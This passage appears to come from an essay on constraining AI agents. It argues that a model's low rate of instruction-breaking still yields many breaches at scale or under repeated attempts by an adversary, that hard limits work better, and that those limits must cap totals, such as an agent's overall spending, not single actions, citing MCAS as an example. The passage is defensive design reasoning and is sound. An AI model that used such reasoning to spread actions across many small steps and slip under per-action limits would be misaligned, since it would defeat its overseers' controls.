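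Testers can measure how often a model breaks an instruction, and a low rate may be good enough for harmless tasks. A bookshop could accept a model that does so once in 10,000 requests. But at that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would have about 100 breaches daily, and a person who could make 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one. A servo limit has no such breach rate while the hardware works, because no command can move the elevator past the limit.

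A hard limit can still restrict the wrong quantity. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, limited how far each activation could move the stabilizer but not the total movement. A shopping agent limited to $50 per purchase has the same flaw, since it could spend $5,000 over 100 purchases. The software has to limit total spending on every account the agent can reach.
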